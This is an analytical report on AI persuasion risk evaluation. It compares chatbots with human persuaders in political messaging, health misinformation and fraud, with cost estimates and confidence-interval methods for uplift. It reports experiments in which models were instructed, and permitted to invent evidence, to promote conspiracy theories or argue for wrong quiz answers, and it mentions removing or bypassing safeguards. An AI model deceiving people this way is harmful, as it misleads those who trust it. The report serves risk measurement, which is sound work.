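No message in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues clearly increased vaccination, but the trial was too small to show whether the shifts in intention led to more vaccination. After 45 days, the odds that a child had received the vaccine were 1.72 times as high with the usual chatbot as in the control group, with an interval from 0.89 to 3.31. This range is compatible with anything from a slight drop in the odds to a tripling. A trial would need about 1,350 parents in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 10% of children vaccinated. In this trial, between 208 and 230 parents per group answered at 45 days.

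The rate at which intentions convert into behaviour also depends on the direction of persuasion. A parent who decides in favour of a vaccine must book an appointment, get the child there and perhaps pay, while a parent who decides against it only has to do nothing. An evaluator who applies the conversion rate from a vaccine-promotion trial to misinformation may therefore underestimate the harm. Where the law requires vaccination, the evaluator may instead overestimate the harm, because refusing takes effort, as it did for many American parents after Wakefield's paper.

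### What tests of AI falsehoods have measured

An early comparison of AI and human health misinformation measured whether people could spot it. In 2023, Spitale and colleagues showed 697 people true and false tweets, some by real Twitter users and some by GPT-3. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that participants scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets by humans and 0.89 for those by GPT-3, which means they missed 8% and 11% respectively. The study did not measure whether the false tweets changed anyone's mind, although it is often taken as evidence that AI is better at misinforming people. The human tweets were also ordinary ones, so the results don't show how GPT-3 compares with a popular influencer's best work.

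Much of the newer writing on AI-generated health misinformation still doesn't compare its persuasiveness with that of a human. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that people have difficulty telling AI-written health misinformation from human-written misinformation, and that their willingness to share a claim does not necessarily match how accurate they think it is. *Generative AI and health misinformation* gives plausible reasons why the AI version might persuade more, such as its fluency, its neat causal explanations and its ability to adapt to a reader's worries. These reasons justify a test, but a human who knows their audience can do all three. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* randomised participants to read a misleading article attributed to an AI or to a human. AI had written the article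 in both cases, so this comparison measures the effect of the label rather than the author.

The strongest evidence that AI can instil false beliefs comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 were randomly assigned to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. The prompt explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence, except in the third row of the table.

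| Model | Shift when arguing for the theory | Shift when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |

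Each figure is the average change in belief in the direction the model argued. A seventh version, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory despite being instructed to promote it, so belief fell by 14.0 points. That model's contribution would be negative for someone trying to spread conspiracy theories, unless they could bypass its safeguards.

Participants chose their own theories, so the experiments were not specifically about health. Some theories were related to health, such as chemtrails or the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but neither directly implies that anyone should refuse a treatment. The experiments had no human persuader. They also had no control group, because earlier studies with the same procedure had found almost no change among people who talked with the AI about something else. The figures are therefore best read as estimates of AI's total effect on undecided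 people, not of uplift.

Comparing the 13.6 points for AI with the 1.4 points for a flagged Facebook story doesn't show that AI is ten times as persuasive as human misinformation. The two studies differ in subject, audience and medium, and the first figure reflects several minutes of attention while the second reflects a single view. Neither study can rule out that a follower who sees an influencer's posts every day for a month might move just as far as the people in the AI study.

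The results support the finding from Facebook that misleading people doesn't require false statements. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be accurate, only 5.9% of its checkable claims for the conspiracy theories were clearly false, yet it raised belief in them by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. Among the newer models, Claude changed people's beliefs more than Gemini did, although only 40.7% of Claude's claims for the theories were false, compared with 88.6% of Gemini's. That comparison is rough, since the models differ in many other ways and Gemini followed its instructions less often.

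Human misinformation also spreads because believers pass it on, and AI was less effective at getting people to do this. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the share of participants willing to post in its favour rose by just under 9 percentage points, but either increase could be due to chance. Gemini produced no clear change either. After the models argued against a theory, that share fell by 23.9 points. The posts were hypothetical, but they suggest that a chatbot can change what someone privately believes without making them willing to promote it.

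### Why nobody pits skilled misinformers against AI

To measure uplift properly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an AI or a skilled human misinformer, with both making the same false claim about a real treatment. Such a study is hard to justify. The harm could come months later, when a participant skips a vaccine or stops taking a medicine, and the researchers would have no way to know. They would also have to pay activists to practise on the public, or train other people to lie about medicine. A more skilled human would be a better comparator but would mislead more people, making the study even harder to justify.

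The best argument that such a study could be acceptable is that corrections work. Costello and colleagues warned participants beforehand that the information might be inaccurate. Participants whom the AI had tried to convince then had a second conversation, in which another AI used the transcript of the first to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. A transcript of a human conversation would work equally well. However, the researchers measured the recovery within the same session, and a participant who closes the browser early never sees the correction. That risk may be tolerable for a theory about the moon landing, but it is much less so for a claim that insulin is unnecessary.

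Researchers have therefore relied on substitutes. Some studies show participants posts that are already circulating, and others use natural experiments, in which researchers don't expose anyone to misinformation. Neither approach allows a matched AI condition with the same audience and amount of attention. The Gemini experiments by Akbulut and colleagues included health but used information cards instead of a human persuader. The closest to a direct comparison of AI and human deception is the trivia quiz by Liu and colleagues. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude lowered quiz takers' accuracy by about twice as many points as paid humans did, on questions where a mistake cost a little money.

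Using a fictional disease would bring the contest closer to health misinformation. In one experiment described in the APA statement, people who had read an anti-vaccine conspiracy theory were less likely to say they would immunise an imaginary child against an invented illness. Human persuaders and an AI could both argue against an invented vaccine, and participants would have no real treatment to refuse. This would measure skill at misleading strangers, which is roughly what an anonymous account needs. It would probably overstate what AI adds for an influencer or a television host, because it leaves out the followers who already believe them.

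## Adding reach and cost

In nearly every contest between AI and human persuaders so far, the participants had agreed to take part before anyone tried to persuade them. A campaign or a swindler has to find an audience first, and usually pays for each attempt. The number of people an actor changes therefore depends on price as well as persuasive skill:

people changed = (budget / cost per person reached) × effect per person reached

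The effect is the share of people reached who change because of the message. The cost per person reached includes the cost of failed attempts. If a letter costs 50 cents and one recipient in five reads it, each person reached costs $2.50.

Suppose the residents' group campaigning for a tram line has $6,000 to spend. It can pay for advertisements that bring people to a chatbot, or send postcards written by its volunteers.

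| Invented case | Cost per person reached | People reached | Share persuaded | People changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversation | $3.00 | 2,000 | 6% | 120 |
| Postcard | $0.60 | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |

The conversation is three times as persuasive as the postcard but costs five times as much, so the weaker message wins. An evaluator who tested only the messages would report an uplift of 4 percentage points. For a fixed budget, the uplift in people is:

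uplift = budget × (AI effect / AI cost − human effect / human cost)

Here it is −80 people. The formula stops working when a channel runs out of people to reach. If only 5,000 residents read their post, postcards can change no more than 100 of them, and the chatbot changes more if at least 2,000 residents are willing to talk to it.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues applied this reasoning to their two experiments. In the first, the chatbot (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and the teacher's video still had nearly equal effects when 3,412 participants returned five weeks later, at 0.206 and 0.196 points on the five-point scale. Whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a teacher called Nicole made no measurable difference.

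The second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements on three issues. The table shows the increase, relative to the control, in the share of people who took the side being argued for.

| Position argued | Chatbot | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| For in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 12.5 points | 9.7 points |
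| For letting transgender people choose their restroom | 6.0 points | 9.8 points |

Across the three issues, the chatbot and the advertisements were within about a tenth of a point of each other. Only the gap on restrooms, where the advertisement did better, was clearly more than chance.

Because the messages tied, any cost advantage for AI had to come from reach. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot and compared them with showing the video as an unskippable YouTube ad.

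| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's social networks | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Human video on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

The unpaid advertisements on Meta reached 14,523 accounts and got 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. Even with the reward, users said nothing in 59% of the conversations.

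Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to yield 5,500 persuaded people. Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary campaign methods are much easier to scale. They estimate that a month of YouTube advertising would persuade 21,000 people, and that showing the paid Meta advertisement to half of American adults would persuade 57,000. They say the Meta figure may be an upper limit, partly because people may respond more readily to a university's advertisement than to a campaign's.

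### The assumption that decides the comparison

Five weeks after the first experiment, the chatbot and the video each had an effect of about 5 percentage points on support for in-state tuition. Chen and colleagues assumed that outside the survey the chatbot would have its full effect and the video would have 1% of its effect, or 0.05 points. Dividing the cost of a conversation or a view by the corresponding effect gives the cost per person persuaded.

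The 1% is the lowest estimate from a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners, whose answers ranged up to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues chose it because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Human video | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $100 | $48 to $74 |
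| Video keeps 14% of its effect | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| Video keeps 60% | $1.70 | $48 to $74 |
| YouTube views at Google's listed prices | $5 to $16 | $48 to $74 |
| Chatbot keeps half of its effect | $100 | $96 to $147 |
| Video and chatbot both keep 14% | $7 | $341 to $526 |

The result depends most on how much of its survey effect the video keeps, since the experts' range of answers alone changes the video's cost sixtyfold. A conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as a view, so the chatbot is cheaper only if the share of its survey effect that it keeps is at least 48 to 74 times the video's share. The published assumptions put that ratio at 100, but with the median expert's answer it is at most about 7. The video becomes cheaper than every chatbot method once it keeps just over 2% of its effect.

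The comparison also depends on the price of a view. Google's data showed a price of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, but Chen and colleagues used $50, which practitioners reported paying during the 2024 election. Their estimate also treats someone who typed a single line after clicking an advertisement as equal to a survey participant, who typically took four turns. Counting only people who wrote at least twice raises the cost with the $1 reward from $53 to about $73. A "vote" in the simulation is a person who supports a tuition policy five weeks later. The estimates exclude the cost of making the video and building the chatbot.

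Both the 1% and the $50 favour the chatbot, so the published comparison is close to the best case for AI. A best case is reasonable for setting an upper limit on a risk, but readers can easily mistake it for a forecast. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports the figures from the journal version, now $48 to $75 against $100, as estimates of what persuasion costs. Even if a better model doubled the chatbot's effect, its cost would fall only to between $24 and $37, still several times the $7 implied by the median expert.

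### Text canvassing in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the American congressional elections of November 2026 had a chance to use chatbots on people who hadn't signed up for a study. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi's campaign reported that about 400 of the 23,000 people it texted (1.7%) had a back-and-forth conversation with its chatbot. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that runs such chatbots, reported over 35,000 conversations from more than 3 million texts (about 1.2%). Earlier in the year, the group Defend Our Courts texted 1.1 million undecided voters before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election and told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 had responded (about 0.9%).

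Tadepalli cites the West Virginia figure as evidence that only 1.7% of voters responded at all and that 10–20% of those stayed for an hour or more. The 1.7% is based on conversations, so it may exclude people who replied once and stopped. The 10–20% comes from Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, who was describing people who reply to such chatbots in general. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), Santalucia gives the same 10–20% for people who exchange ten or more texts, and puts the response rate at 5–10%. His firm's conversations were about 1% of its texts, so most responses apparently didn't become conversations. He also has a commercial interest in the numbers. Tadepalli's broader point still holds, because about 99 in 100 people never had a conversation.

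Human canvassers can match the chatbot's reach. Before the 2025 election for the same Wisconsin court, the Working Families Party had more than 25,605 conversations at doors and by phone, according to its *WFP Memo* (2025). The chatbot's 10,000 responses are less than half as many, though they probably took far less labour.

If the Wisconsin respondents moved as much as participants in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, where the lasting effect was 5 percentage points, the chatbot won about 500 supporters. That is 0.045 points per person texted, almost the same as the 0.05 points assumed for a view of the video. To match $100 per person persuaded, the whole operation could cost no more than about 4.5 cents per text. The real effect may well be smaller, since some respondents may only have asked to be left alone.

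Campaigns also use these conversations to gauge voters' support. The company Convos rates each voter's support from 0 to 100, and Parsi used his chatbot's ratings to decide whom to phone himself. In that case the AI helps a human persuade, and a test of the chatbot alone would not measure that gain.

### AI-made advertisements

Campaigns spent much more visibly on advertisements made with AI. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated the total at $187 million or more, with over 90% of it supporting Republicans. The headline's claim that the advertisements didn't sway voters is based on the opinions of analysts and strategists. One of them, Basil Smikle, thought many of the advertisements, such as one showing Democrats hiding inside a Trojan horse,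 were too absurd to work.

Many of the Republicans lost, but an advertisement can win votes for a candidate who still loses. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026) reports that Republicans were also outspending Democrats on Senate advertising overall, by $267 million to $196 million in the two weeks to 11 October. Their losses are therefore evidence against the effectiveness of all their advertising, whether or not AI made it.

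The sample is also skewed. The Wesleyan Media Project found AI-made advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). It could have missed unlabelled advertisements that looked real, and those may have been the better ones. By early September it had found 164 AI-made advertisements, with just under $80 million spent on them. That was roughly 3% of spending on all political advertising, which had already reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to the project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*.

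AI clearly lowers the cost of production. The Republican firm FP1 Strategies made a 30-second advertisement with AI in a day, for a small fraction of the cost of filming it, according to Campaigns & Elections' *'A Parody Tool'*. Suppose AI cuts the production cost from $100,000 to $5,000, and airtime costs 5 cents a view. A campaign that buys a million views then pays 5.5 cents for each instead of 15. At 100 million views, the cost per view falls only from 5.1 cents to just over 5, so the saving matters mostly to small campaigns.

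### Do laboratory results carry over?

Tadepalli argues that they don't. People in experiments have volunteered their attention, may not hold their views very strongly and treat the AI as a trusted source, whereas a canvasser first has to get people to listen. Besides the midterm figures, he points out that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, even though Republicans had bought most of the AI-made advertisements. He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations in the report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, and many had to write replies to their own posts.

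Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade people and has made persuasion very cheap in theory. But he thinks getting someone's attention is hard, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these bottlenecks to hold back good uses of persuasive AI as much as harmful ones.

The texting figures support both of them on attention. There is less evidence for Tadepalli's stronger claim, that AI persuasion has failed outside the laboratory. An election has no control group, and polls can miss by four points for many reasons. Ordinary advertising late in a general election gains a fraction of a point, so AI could have doubled that without anyone noticing. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024 and covers much older models. The best study of human trolls also found no detectable effect, so the failure of AI-assisted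 trolls is weak evidence that AI adds nothing.

Missing evidence is informative only if a real effect would have been visible. If chatbots could move a whole electorate by ten points, people would have noticed in the November election, but an extra 500 supporters among 1.1 million people, or 0.045 percentage points, would not be noticeable in the result. Even an ideal experiment that randomly chose whom to text would need about 19 million voters in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

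A campaign could get a much better answer by randomising after people reply. Everyone would receive the same opening text, and those who answered would be randomly assigned to the persuasive chatbot or to one that discussed something neutral. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers used much the same design on doorsteps. Detecting a 5-point effect would then take about 1,600 people in each group. The Wisconsin operation had enough respondents for this if a third of them answered a later survey.

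Chatbots' reach may not stay low, because voters increasingly start conversations with them. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver who found that chatbots didn't recognise the office he was running for. He set up profiles for himself and his opponents on the election site Ballotpedia so that the chatbots would have information to draw on. Someone who asks a chatbot about a ballot has already given it their attention, so the obstacle that Tadepalli and Simon describe largely disappears.

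Most of that reach belongs to the companies that run the chatbots. The main chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, according to Chen and colleagues. A change to the models that shifted the opinion of one user in a thousand would affect 121,000 people at almost no cost per person reached. A campaign cannot buy those conversations at that price and can only try to influence what the models find, as the Denver candidate did. An evaluator should therefore estimate reach separately for a developer and for an outside actor using its product.

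### When labour is the main cost

The cost of fraud depends more on wages than on airtime. Heiding and colleagues needed 34 minutes for each spear-phishing email written by hand. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, that would cost $8.50, about 200 times the AI's four cents. But an evaluator who uses ordinary wages would overstate how much AI saves a scam compound, where trafficked labour can still cost less than the models.

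Covert propaganda depends on both labour and reach. The site DCWeekly published more articles after it began using AI, so its cost per article probably fell. But cheaper articles change more minds only if more people read them, and an operation that has to reply to its own posts doesn't have enough readers.

### Four fields side by side

The human effects in the table are on different outcomes, so they cannot be ranked. In all four fields, the evidence is better on what people say or do immediately than on the final vote, purchase, payment or vaccination.

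| Field | Outcome | Typical human effect | Reach | Cost | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political messaging | Vote or policy support | 0 to 0.8 points in share of support, for letters and advertisements late in a general election | Millions by advertising; about 1% of people texted by a chatbot converse with it | About $200 per vote by television; $7 to $100 per supporter by online video, using the figures of Chen and colleagues | Strong for traditional contact, weak for AI in real campaigns |
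| Commercial advertising | Sales | 0.014% more sales for 1% more television advertising | Most households, for a brand that can pay | About 16 cents per person in one retailer's online campaign | Good for large brands on average, poor for single campaigns |
| Consumer fraud | Compliance, then money lost | 16% of older adults contacted went along with a false official | 32% answered the phone or called back | Mostly labour, at anything from professional wages to almost nothing | Fair for compliance, poor for payments |
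| Health misinformation | Intention to vaccinate, then vaccination | About a 6-point fall in the share intending to vaccinate, after five false posts | Flagged stories got about 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links on Facebook in three months | Little per post for someone who already has followers; no good estimate of what building the audience costs | Fair for intentions, poor for behaviour |

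## How doubt about the baseline carries into the uplift estimate

Any error in the measured human effect carries over into the uplift estimate. Some of this error is due to chance, which statistics can describe quite well. The rest comes from measuring the wrong people, or measuring at the wrong time or in the wrong conditions, and confidence intervals don't account for it.

### The error in a difference

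The standard error of an estimate is roughly how much the estimate would vary if researchers repeated the study many times. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, and the variance is the standard error squared. For an AI effect A and a human effect H:

Var(A − H) = Var(A) + Var(H) − 2 × Cov(A, H)

The covariance, Cov(A, H), measures how far the two errors move together. In a head-to-head experiment they do, because both effects use the same control group. If that group happens to contain unusually ungenerous people, both the AI and the canvassers look better than they are. The covariance is then the variance of the control group's average, a result that *A complex meta-regression model to identify effective features of interventions* (2024) uses for medical trials with several treatments. In the difference, the control group drops out:

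A − H = (AI average − control average) − (human average − control average) = AI average − human average

An evaluator who wants only the difference therefore doesn't need a control group, but anyone who wants the ratio or the total effect does.

The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shows how much this matters. The figures come from the revised version of the paper and are in pence out of a £1 bonus. The standard errors and variances were calculated from the intervals.

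| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval | Standard error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI against control | 21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 | 2.40 | 5.75 |
| Canvassers against control | 6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 | 2.58 | 6.64 |
| AI against canvassers | 14.7 | 11.3 to 18.1 | 1.73 | 3.01 |

A reader who had only the first two rows might add their variances and get an interval for the difference of 7.8 to 21.6, twice as wide as the real one. With all three rows, the reader can recover the covariance by rearranging the formula, as *Network Meta-Analysis* (2022) does:

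Cov(A, H) = (5.75 + 6.64 − 3.01) / 2 = 4.69

This should equal the variance of the control group's average gift, and it seems about right. It implies a standard error of 2.2 pence, which is what we would expect from a control group of 341 people if their gifts had a standard deviation of 40 pence.

### Why the ratio is less stable

The AI raised about 3.2 times as much as the canvassers (21.3 pence compared with 6.6). If the canvassers' true effect was 3 pence lower, at 3.6, and the AI's was as measured, the ratio would be 5.9. If the canvassers' effect was 3 pence higher, at 9.6, the ratio would be 2.2. The difference between the two effects changes by 3 pence in both cases, but the ratio rises by 2.7 in the first and falls by 1.0 in the second. This asymmetry grows as the human effect gets closer to zero.

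In *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists, Franz (2007) explains that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no expected value, because there is always some chance that the denominator will be close to zero. Averaging many such ratios can give an estimate no better than a single ratio. An evaluator who tests ten issues should therefore average the AI effects and the human effects separately before dividing.

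The delta method, the usual shortcut for calculating a ratio's confidence interval, treats the ratio as changing linearly with errors in its numerator and denominator, so the interval extends equally far above and below the estimate. For the donations, the interval is 1.2 to 5.2. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) showed in simulations that such intervals can contain the true ratio less often than their stated confidence level when the denominator is close to zero.

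### Fieller's interval

A better method dates from 1940 and bears the name of the statistician E. C. Fieller. It tests every possible ratio against the data and keeps the ones that survive, which is how *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents it. The steps are:

1. Choose a candidate ratio r.
2. Calculate A − r × H. If r is the true ratio, this should be zero apart from chance.
3. Calculate its standard error, which is the square root of Var(A) − 2r × Cov(A, H) + r² × Var(H).
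4. Keep r if the result of step 2 is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.
5. Repeat for other values of r. The values kept form the interval.

Four candidates for the donation ratio come out as follows.

| Candidate ratio | A − r × H | Standard error | Standard errors from zero | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 | 3.7 | 2.20 | reject |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 0.25 | keep |
| 11 | −51.3 | 26.6 | 1.93 | keep |
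| 12 | −57.9 | 29.1 | 1.99 | reject |

Nobody has to try values one by one, because the two ends of the interval solve a quadratic equation, with z = 1.96:

r² × (H² − z² Var(H)) − 2r × (AH − z² Cov(A, H)) + (A² − z² Var(A)) = 0

With the donation figures, the equation is 18.06r² − 245.1r + 431.6 = 0, and its solutions are 2.1 and 11.5. These limits are recalculated from rounded published figures, so the upper one could be anywhere from about 11 to 12, though rounding hardly changes the lower one. The evidence supports "at least twice as much as the canvassers" better than "more than three times".

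Most of the width of the ratio's interval comes from the small control group, whose variance of 4.69 makes up 71% of the variance of the canvassers' effect and 82% of the AI's. With 1,500 people in the control group instead of 341, the interval for the ratio would have been about 2.2 to 6.3, while the interval for the difference would have stayed the same. An evaluator who plans to publish a ratio should therefore spend more on the control group than one who plans to publish a difference.

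If the human effect is not clearly different from zero, Fieller's interval has no upper limit or includes every value. The June version of the donation result comes very close to this. The canvassers' effect was 6.4 pence, with an interval of 0.0 to 12.8, and the AI's was 17.2 pence. The ratio of the AI's effect to the canvassers' is 2.7, with a lower limit of about 1.6 and no useful upper limit.

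The 30-fold ratio between a chatbot and late campaign contact is even more uncertain. The interval for campaign contact ran from below zero to 0.55 points, so even if the chatbot's 4 points were exact, any ratio above about 7 would be consistent with the data, as would negative ratios.

Franz cites a proof that any method that always gives finite limits can be wrong far more often than its stated confidence level implies, so an endless interval is not a fault in the method. He also warns against reporting ratios only when their intervals are finite, because the 95% guarantee then no longer holds. When the human effect could be zero, the evaluator should report the difference, not the ratio.

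### A borrowed human baseline

A human baseline borrowed from another study has its own control group, so the control groups' sampling errors don't cancel, and the variance of the uplift estimate is the sum of the variances of the AI and human effects. Neither variance includes the uncertainty about whether the human effect would have been the same on the new audience.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, measured the human baseline for one issue and borrowed it for the other because of a technical fault. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 people through Prolific and assigned each person to one of the two issues. Chatbots running on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4 argued for in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants or against a $15 minimum wage. On each issue, a short video made by people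 was meant to provide the human baseline. The immigration video worked, but the minimum-wage video appeared as a blank page. The researchers moved the people who had seen the blank page into the control group and took a human effect from the earlier study by Chen and colleagues, in which similar participants had watched a campaign advertisement against the $15 wage.

The table shows the rise, in percentage points, in the share of people taking the side argued for, with standard errors in brackets.

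| Issue and human baseline | AI effect | Human effect | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, measured in the same experiment | 20.3 (0.9) | 13.5 (1.3) | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Minimum wage, borrowed as it stood | 13.6 (0.7) | 9.7 (1.6) | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Minimum wage, borrowed and reweighted | 13.6 (0.7) | 5.9 (0.8) | 7.7 | 2.3 |

The last two rows have the same AI effect and the same advertisement. The uplift nearly doubles because of a statistical adjustment to the human baseline. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) points out that Fieller's method also works for two independent samples of different sizes. Here, the method gives an interval for the ratio of just over 1.0 to 2.1 before the adjustment and 1.8 to 3.2 after it.

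The adjustment accounts for differences between the two samples. Chen, Kalla and Le compared ten characteristics, and nine differed by more than chance would readily explain. The earlier participants were slightly older, more often white and more often male. They were also less favourable to in-state tuition, scoring 2.60 on a five-point scale against 2.80 for the later participants. Each gap is small, but it could still matter because an advertisement can affect one political group much more than another.

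Reweighting gives more weight to people in the old study who resemble participants in the new one. Suppose, in an invented case, that half of the old sample leaned left and an advertisement moved them by 4 points, while it moved everyone else by 12. The average effect is 8 points. If three quarters of the new sample lean left, each left-leaning person in the old study gets a weight of 1.5 (75% / 50%) and everyone else gets 0.5 (25% / 50%). The average becomes 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 12, or 6 points. With ten characteristics at once, a statistical model estimates the weights. The version used here, a Hajek-style estimator, divides by the total of the weights in each group so that a few very large ones don't inflate the result:

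reweighted effect = Σ(weight × outcome) / Σ(weight) among people shown the advertisement − the same quantity in the control group

This weighting corrects only for differences that both studies recorded. The ten characteristics don't include people's starting opinion on the minimum wage, which probably matters more than any of them. The outcome is based on how many people end up opposing the $15 wage, and the new participants began at an average of about 4.15 out of 5 in favour. If the earlier participants began closer to the middle, more of them were close to switching, and weights based on age and party would only partly correct for that.

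The weights also can't correct for changes in the news between the two studies or differences between the two surveys, and they can't represent kinds of people who didn't take the first survey. Reweighting also reduced the standard error, which is odd because unequal weights usually make an estimate less precise. It seems wiser to keep the original standard error of 1.6 points, which widens the interval for the 7.7-point difference from 5.6–9.8 to about 4.3–11.1.

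Immigration offers a rough test of borrowing an earlier result, because both studies had a human video on that issue. The earlier advertisement gained 19.1 points and the later video 13.5. If the later video had failed too, the researchers could have borrowed the 19.1, and the AI's lead would have been 1.2 points before any reweighting instead of 6.8. The two short videos may have been different, so part of the drop could reflect a weaker message.

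If the minimum-wage advertisement had lost the same proportion of its effect, it would have gained about 6.9 points. That is closer to the reweighted figure than to the original, which suggests the adjustment at least went in the right direction.

One such comparison can't show how much human effects typically shift between studies. But even a modest typical shift, with a standard deviation of 3 points, would widen the interval for the unadjusted 3.9-point difference from (0.5, 7.3) to (−2.9, 10.7).

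Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in AI capability have made the models substantially more persuasive, since the earlier study found chatbots and advertisements about equal. On immigration, though, the chatbot effect was 20.3 points in both studies, and the AI led in the new one because the human video did worse. The new audience may have been harder to persuade, in which case the newer models must have been more persuasive to get the same 20.3 points. Or the video may have been weaker, in which case the models hadn't improved much on that issue. Settling this would require testing the old advertisement or the old model on the new audience.

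For two of the four models, whether AI beat the minimum-wage advertisement also depends on the choice of baseline. GPT-4.1 gained 11.7 points and Grok 4 gained 12.7. Their leads of 2.0 and 3.0 points over the advertisement's unadjusted gain of 9.7 could be due to chance, but their leads of 5.8 and 6.8 points over its reweighted gain of 5.9 are clear.

A second experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people, had no human group. Chen, Kalla and Le left it out because earlier models had already beaten the human video and they considered the existing human estimates close enough to use for comparison. But everyone in this experiment heard arguments against their own view, unlike the audiences behind those estimates. Any claim that the three models tested only here (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3) outperform campaign advertisements therefore depends on human effects measured in other experiments.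 Chen, Kalla and Le object to such comparisons in other people's work because participants and settings differ between studies.

### Errors that push in a known direction

Several other problems bias the human baseline, and most have a predictable direction.

| Problem | Human baseline | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Few human persuaders | too high or too low by luck | less certain, no fixed direction |
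| Average persuader, when the actor would use its best | too low | too high |
| Best persuader chosen and scored on the same data | too high | too low |
| Humans unprepared or bored | too low | too high |
| Published human effects selected for being large | too high | too low |
| Humans measured later than the AI | too low | too high |
| Baseline from before professionals used AI | too low for today | too high for today |

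In text conversations, the best persuader may be only slightly better than the average one. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that, within a group, persuaders' true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If canvassers vary this much, the best of 19 would be about 1.3 points above the average. A firm that could identify that canvasser and use nobody else would cut the AI's lead from 5.9 points to about 4.6.

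The most skilled canvassers are hard to identify. Each canvasser held about 51 policy conversations. If participants' attitudes have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for where they started (a plausible assumption), each canvasser's average has a standard error of 2.8 points, four times the real spread in skill. The top scorer would typically appear to be about 5 points above the group, but only about 0.3 points of that would be skill. Using that score as the human baseline would hide most of the AI's lead, because luck inflated the score.

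Coaching the debaters added 1.0 point, with an interval up to 2.5, which is the best available guide to how much weak elicitation understates human persuasion. If the unpractised canvassers had gained the full 2.5 points from coaching, the AI's lead over them would have been 3.4 points. They might have gained more than the debaters did, since the debaters had already prepared.

Poor elicitation of the model has the opposite effect, lowering the uplift estimate, and the error can be just as large. In the second experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, GPT-5 gained 20.4 points when told only to persuade, but 11.0 when told to rely on information. The second prompt had been the most effective in earlier tests on other models. An evaluator who chose it for that reason would have nearly halved GPT-5's measured effect, a larger change than most of the human–AI gaps under discussion.

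Publication bias affects borrowed baselines most. Suppose advertisements truly gain 2 points, each study has a standard error of 1.5, and journals print only results clearly above zero. Only estimates above about 2.9 points appear, and they average 3.9. If the AI effect is 6 points, the uplift would seem to be about 2 points when it is really 4. Journals may also prefer striking AI results, which would inflate the AI estimate, so the net bias could understate or overstate the uplift. The first study by Chen and colleagues used a past success more safely. They chose a three-minute immigration video because it had worked unusually well before, then measured its effect again on new people, though it is still a better video than most campaigns have.

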